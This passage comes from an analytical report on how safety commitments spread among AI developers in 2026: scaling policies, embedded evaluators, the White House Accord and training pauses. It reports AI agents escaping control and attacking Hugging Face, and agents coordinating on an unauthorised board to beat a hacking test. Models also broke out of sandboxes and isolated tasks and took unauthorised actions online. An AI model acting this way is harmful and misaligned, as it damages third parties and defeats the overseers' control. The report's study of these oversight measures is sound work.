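OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after establishing that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic's earlier footnote worked in much the same way. Under version 3.0, Anthropic owes the stricter industry measures only once it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are behaving well, unless it has a clear lead. Unlike OpenAI's promise, Anthropic's therefore does not apply when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

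### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and newer models had appeared by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and were now more concerned with competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to meet the highest standards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

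Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to promise to stop alone while its competitors raced ahead.

The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop and promote the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on protections, give regulators something to build on and produce agreement about the risks. He thought the old policy had done some of this, and that Anthropic's models would have been easier to misuse without it, because the stated goal had forced many departments to cooperate.

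But the threat of a pause had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would do it great harm and, in Karnofsky's view, bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. GovAI also noted the perverse incentive. Karnofsky's account is persuasive because it is unflattering to his own employer. It also supports a different remedy, keeping the promise and letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

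Karnofsky also doubted that pausing would persuade anyone. Anthropic might spend years unable to show either that its models were safe or that they were dangerous, and a pause during that time would look like a false alarm. Some companies close behind the leaders would see it "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He acknowledged that a lone pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but did not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

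Karnofsky was asked whether Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom by being the first to openly give up such a promise. He replied that waiting would be worse, because a company that abandoned its promise just as it was about to take effect would teach others that such promises last only until they become inconvenient.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he treated the change as a question of trust. He pointed out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Another critic recalled that, in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had described it as an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

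Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that. But he also argued that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a generous reading of the 2023 version. Its only explicit exception was for an extreme emergency, and it specifically excluded other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

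Karnofsky and the critics mostly agree about what Anthropic did but disagree about the purpose of a promise. He treats the policy as a management tool, which a company should improve when it works badly. The critics treat it as information for outsiders, who can rely on it only if it is hard to change. A norm cascade requires a promise that outsiders can rely on, because rivals deciding whether to follow have to predict what the first company will do when restraint puts it at a disadvantage.

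In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations drift towards disaster when each exception that causes no harm makes the next one seem normal. Engineers had seen damaged seals on space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986, and each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues note that AI has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, and that developers write and enforce their own policies. They chose three well-documented disasters and do not claim to show how often such drift ends in disaster. But a clause that relaxes safeguards when a rival is careless makes the drift part of the policy, because the acceptable level of risk then depends on the least careful competitor.

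### When the first company waits for the others

The threshold model shows what can happen when the company that would have gone first decides to wait. In the earlier example of six developers, A would adopt a limit alone, and the others would then follow. Suppose A now wants all five others to go first, as F does. No company has a threshold of zero any more, so none adopts the limit, even though only A's threshold has changed.

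If all six have already adopted the limit, A's change has no immediate effect, because each developer still sees five others. But it matters if F leaves. With A's original threshold, nobody would follow. Now A leaves as soon as F does, E leaves because it sees only three others, and then D, C and B leave in turn. A conditional commitment can help sustain existing restraint but cannot start it, and a single departure can end that restraint.

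Some of the earlier models favoured conditional commitments, but the one that succeeded in the race game started safe and then copied the opponent. OpenAI's clause is closer to this strategy than Anthropic's version 3.0, because OpenAI starts with its safeguards in place. Anthropic promises to adopt the stricter measures before others do only if it is well ahead. Its separate plans partly make up for this, because it intends to carry them out whatever its rivals do.

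Whether Anthropic lost anything useful by giving up its promise to stop alone depends on its competitors. If they would prefer to restrain themselves as long as others did, a company willing to go first is valuable, and Anthropic's giving up that role makes restraint less likely. If some of them would race in any case, as Karnofsky believes, there may be no tipping point, and stopping alone would only have lost Anthropic customers to them. Karnofsky did not name these companies or describe his evidence. Competitors' responses to the old policy help little in settling the question, because Anthropic never had to pause under it and their reaction to a pause was never tested.

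Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how to apply a norm from the more damaging disputes over whether it is right, and this distinction gives more reason for concern. Anthropic's earlier revisions mostly concerned how to apply its policy, such as which tests to run and how often. In version 3.0, it argued that a responsible company should not promise to stop alone. This gives an easy defence to companies that never wanted to make the promise, because the argument comes from the norm's best-known supporter.

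On the other hand, Anthropic explained the change at length and published the old versions beside the new one. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Anthropic's need to justify the change is evidence that a norm still existed. Panke and Petersohn's account also fits, because the promise to pause was so precise that when circumstances changed, Anthropic had to keep it or drop it. The newer statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" is vague enough to be consistent with almost anything the company does.

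Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about a year before version 3.0, so version 3.0 did not cause other developers to loosen their terms. Anthropic's footnote may have influenced the two companies, if it does date from October 2024, or all three may have reacted separately to the same competition. The reasoning that credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because it published first would also make it responsible for the spread of exceptions.

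### What spread and what did not

METR recorded which of nine elements appeared in each of the twelve policies, shortly before Anthropic rewrote its own:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
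| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company kept the right to change its policy, but only eight described conditions under which they would stop developing a model. The other four, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, had promised at the Seoul summit not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but they left that promise out of the policies meant to implement it.

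Even the figure of eight overstates the companies' commitment, because METR recorded whether a policy contained an element, not how firmly the company had committed itself to it. The eight include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. By the end of February 2026, the companies that wrote the first three frameworks had all done so.

The practice of publishing frameworks spread because it required little of companies, earned them some goodwill and let each decide what its framework said. A promise to stop even if rivals continued spread only in writing. Sixteen companies accepted it at Seoul, when none expected to have to keep it soon, and the leaders qualified it as their models became more capable. In Schelling's terms, the penalty for holding out was enough to make companies publish a document but not enough to make them accept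 a long pause.

Published frameworks could still increase the pressure for more demanding restraint. Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports, so that a good one embarrasses rivals into improving theirs. That could work for measures that do not slow a company much. He did not expect any frontier developer to pause for long because of its own framework. OpenAI did pause its training six months later, but only after one of its models had escaped.

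## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Two months later Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals, and their responses have clear dates, so the episode is the best recent test of whether one developer's example spreads.

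### The attack on Hugging Face

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had mentioned one or two. About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

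The public learned the scale of the attack from outsiders. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. OpenAI published its own investigation on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

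OpenAI had therefore let evaluators work on its premises before anyone at Anthropic proposed making this permanent. Anthropic also had some experience with outside evaluators working inside the company. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents. These visits were short, and each had a single purpose. Anthropic's September promise was new mainly because it had no end date and covered the company's safety practices in general.

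### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He did not mean that companies should stop training.

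Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. Every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would negotiate common limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Its evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how models were trained and how the finished models behaved. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

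Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), replied favourably. Altman's pledge is hard to explain without Anthropic's example, since he made it within hours and in nearly identical terms. It also required nothing of OpenAI that day, because nobody had yet defined what an embedded evaluator could see or publish. A rival could accept the idea first and decide later how much it would involve.

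On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for evaluators' access or for how they should report their findings, and no settled way to pay for their work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years.

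OpenAI published its own terms four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal practice for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it also gives the company some control over when the public hears bad news.

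### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

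The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". A company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator", in Mascellino's words, should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole system. Anthropic later summarised the third layer as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Neither description of that layer mentions employee-like access, a permanent presence inside the company or a right to publish. A firm that visited once a year and reported privately to the board could presumably fulfil the pledge.

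Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation, offered as Washington's answer to an alarming run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

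The accord's timing, 17 days after Amodei's essay, is weak evidence that he inspired its clause on outside audit. Large companies already have internal controls, internal and external auditors, and board committees for their accounts, and officials could easily have borrowed that arrangement. The clause on stopping models from hacking other systems has a clearer origin. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

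### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited both the company's September promise and the accord. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a group concerned with biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments,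 but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate, fairly narrow task.

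Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI staff used the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

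The published terms allow a fairly close comparison with Anthropic's arrangement. Apollo Research's terms come from its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and its public statements. The third assessor's terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
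| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Internal access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Contact with staff | Employees encouraged to share information freely | Yes, but with limits on publishing what they say | Not specified |
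| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

The two companies differ more in the scope they give evaluators than in the number of people, since Apollo Research is also sending a team of six. METR can follow a problem into another part of Anthropic, whereas Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything outside its agreed task, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

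Under OpenAI's rule on conversations with employees, Apollo Research cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no document proves it, the assessor can report that OpenAI declined, but not the warning itself. The rule protects the company against mistakes and gossip, but also makes it harder to publish what employees know and nobody has written down.

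Transluce's staff will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about it. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them. Rivals and the public will not, even though models that aren't on sale can still affect outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test, not a commercial product.

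The OpenAI terms are strict about financial independence. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

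### The pledge and the accord as rival standards

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, which he thought OpenAI had arranged voluntarily and with credible partners. But he argued that it did not meet Altman's commitment to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers agreed that the programme fell far short of the promise.

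Before the pilot began, Transluce described its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce hopes for a larger agreement in 2027, so it has little reason to understate what OpenAI has offered. That makes its description better evidence than an outside critic's judgment.

OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz considered this plausible, but OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he took the omission as a sign that the company might be retreating from it. He hoped that he was wrong and that the pilot would lead to something better. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

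Both descriptions of the pilot can be accurate because the accord's terms are much weaker than what Altman promised. Before 29 September, the obvious standard for judging OpenAI was Anthropic's offer, which Altman had said he would match. Afterwards OpenAI could point to a weaker standard that the president and five other companies had endorsed. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that a new norm always has to compete with others. In this case a government-sponsored competitor appeared in less than three weeks.

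A more sympathetic explanation is that OpenAI needed longer to prepare. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, and took 33 days to turn its promise into an agreement. OpenAI took 65 days and was negotiating with four organisations at once. Short trials are also a sensible way to test whether outsiders can work with secret material safely. If this explanation is right, the 2027 assessments should last longer and allow assessors to publish results about internal models.

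### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI, the other three developers that signed the accord, have done much less in public. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes autumn work on Anthropic and OpenAI but none on these three, and none of them appears to have announced a comparable agreement with another evaluator.

These companies signed a document that calls for an outside evaluator, but none has yet announced one who works inside the company. They may be negotiating in private, and two months is not long for a company that starts with no arrangement. They also have some experience with outside assessment. METR has run trial risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI has given it access to models. Musk's favourable reply in September has had no visible result so far.

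### What access can establish

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has argued that an evaluator with full access may still be unable to show the public why a conclusion is right. METR's largest recent study of Anthropic illustrates both the value of access and this limit.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders could not have discovered this difference without access to the private version.

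METR published its own conclusions on 5 November. Most of its team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

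Anthropic's explanation for withholding the evidence is reasonable, because publishing methods for faster progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. But without the evidence, a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot check the conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps companies hold back, and publishing a conclusion without its evidence provides only part of that openness.

The study is an imperfect test of the embedded arrangement because it began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The October agreement limits removals to narrow categories, but one of them, details of how models are built, could cover much of what METR would want to show. The first reports under the new terms will reveal how narrow the categories are in practice.

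Full access would not guarantee good tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made this point about the Anthropic agreement, saying that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Outsiders can seldom repeat a test on a model that only one company has.

Other critics doubt the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October agreement that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The objection is serious, but METR does not depend on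 Anthropic for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It also published a less flattering figure than Anthropic had.

Gyges's third complaint, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, is the most serious. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, because the law put them there, but Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's only real sanction would be to tell the public. This would embarrass Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic has promoted the arrangement so heavily, but it would probably not deter Anthropic if the company's survival seemed to be at stake.

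Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, objects more broadly that companies should not set their own limits. Amodei could reply that he agrees in part, since the same essay asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. That request answers the suspicion that he offered voluntary measures in place of a law, but Karpf's objection remains unanswered for the period before a law exists, when Anthropic chooses its evaluators and writes their terms. The accord may have lengthened that period by giving politicians who oppose regulation an agreement to cite, even though its text allows for legislation.

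### Example, alarm and government pressure

All five developers heard about the same attack, read the same essay and signed the same accord, but by late November only Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed to take embedded evaluators. Alarm was therefore not enough by itself to bring about agreement so quickly, even at Meta, which had disclosed an incident of its own. Government pressure was not enough either. Three of Anthropic's four rivals had also not followed its example, so none of these influences had much success alone.

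OpenAI had caused the worst incident and had already invited METR in to investigate, so it would probably have sought more outside assessment that autumn whatever Anthropic did. In the example of six developers and an accident, it resembles the company that would have acted because of the accident alone. Anthropic's influence is clearest in Altman's promise of employee-level access, which went well beyond what METR had needed in August. He would have had little reason to offer it without Amodei's essay.

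That promise had consequences even though OpenAI has not fully kept it. Researchers and journalists compared the pilot with employee-level access and found it inadequate, whereas a year earlier they might have praised any company that let four groups of outsiders into its offices. They could make the comparison only because the assessors had insisted on publishing their terms. A norm cascade depends on this kind of social pressure, which here came more from outside the industry than from Anthropic.

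The accord committed Google, Meta and xAI to some form of outside evaluation, which Anthropic's example had not done, but it also gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. This fits Acharya's account, in which the recipients of an idea keep the parts that suit them. All the signatories agreed to outside evaluation, but so far only Anthropic has given evaluators permanent access and a protected right to publish, the terms that would make an evaluator's work useful to rivals.

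Admitting embedded evaluators is also a mild form of restraint. They take up some office space and staff time and create a risk of leaks and embarrassment, but the company can keep training models as fast as before. If Google or Meta now offered employee-like access without a legal requirement or a new accident to explain, Anthropic's example would deserve more of the credit than it does for OpenAI's pilot.

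## Slowing AI development, August to December 2026

Delaying a model can cost an AI company months of sales, a much larger sacrifice than admitting outside evaluators. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one. The heads of several other companies said they also favoured a slower pace. OpenAI stopped after its models had misbehaved, which a prudent company might do regardless of what its rivals thought. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, which makes it better evidence of a norm. Statements of support require little sacrifice, though they make it harder to defend racing later.

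### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. They include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

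The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that society would have the option, but they did not ask their employers to slow down. Their reason was that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Like the poll in Andreoni's colour game, the letter showed how many people wanted a change. That may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, though employees do not set training schedules.

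### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI began to slow down about five weeks before Amodei's September essay. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It halted any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026).

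On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for a wider slowdown: the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reported that some of this work had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. The hold was temporary, since by mid-November METR was preparing to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet.

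Meanwhile OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and tests. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which should now raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated the monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring continues for as long as the company trains models.

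Some readers suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders could hardly tell the difference. OpenAI's growth had also disappointed investors. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. But evidence of the danger also came from outside OpenAI. Early in August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test.

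Karnofsky had not expected any frontier developer to pause for long because of its own safety framework. OpenAI's framework contributed to this pause, but the pause was short, and the attack had already given the company another reason to stop.

### The September pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. Within hours it said that it had stopped training its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later attributed the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September.

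OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed, so the pause lasted about four weeks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment for training and testing, then had its strongest models attack the barriers around it. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. These findings make it harder to dismiss the pause as marketing.

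OpenAI has not quantified how far the pause set it back against competitors. It said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Both pauses depended on what its own models had done, so they resemble the if-then promises of 2023 more than they resemble the clause OpenAI added in 2025, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

### Calls for a common slowdown

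OpenAI was also calling for an industry-wide slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) appeared three days later, on 9 September.

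Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also in favour. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman also told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside its rivals, a conditional offer that would require somebody else to go first.

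The US government showed little interest in pressing them. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He said critics wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead of China.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

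*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off work on more capable models, many of them to alignment. It is holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

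| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its strongest models | About four weeks | A model's access to the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
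| 30 November | Anthropic | Using each new frontier model for capabilities research | First 14 days | Trial of a speed limit |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until filters improve | Risk of misuse |

Anthropic still sells its current models and uses them in its research. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

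Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. But the example would reassure a company that expected restraint to frighten its shareholders.

Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for other developers, nine months after withdrawing its promise to stop unilaterally. Unlike the promised pause, the delay had a timing and length of Anthropic's choosing, and Anthropic has not promised to do it again. Rivals can infer from the delay that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss, but they cannot predict when.

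### How much time the delay buys

A six-week delay at one company would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, according to the median estimate in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced the estimate with its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

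The figure is small because the delay does not stop research. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods with the help of existing models, and the postponed model will presumably benefit from whatever they find.

The 14-day wait would slow AI development more, though it seems a smaller sacrifice, if it applied to every new model while AI was taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. If that rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, the estimated delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

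In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays were limited because researchers could keep working with a slightly older AI system. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give "an extra year or two". The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so an error in it would affect both.

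Given these results, a six-week delay could give up a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, yet it would barely postpone the danger. The case for the delay therefore rests mainly on what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents the theft of the model, even a short delay could be very valuable. Estimates of when capabilities arrive do not include that benefit.

Critics wanted a much greater slowdown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so it would prefer to pause AI research as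 soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. It still considers Anthropic's wait useful practice for longer ones.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI had already made part of the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Pachocki wanted shared limits and a common measure. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the essay's timing, but it cannot be the source of the idea.

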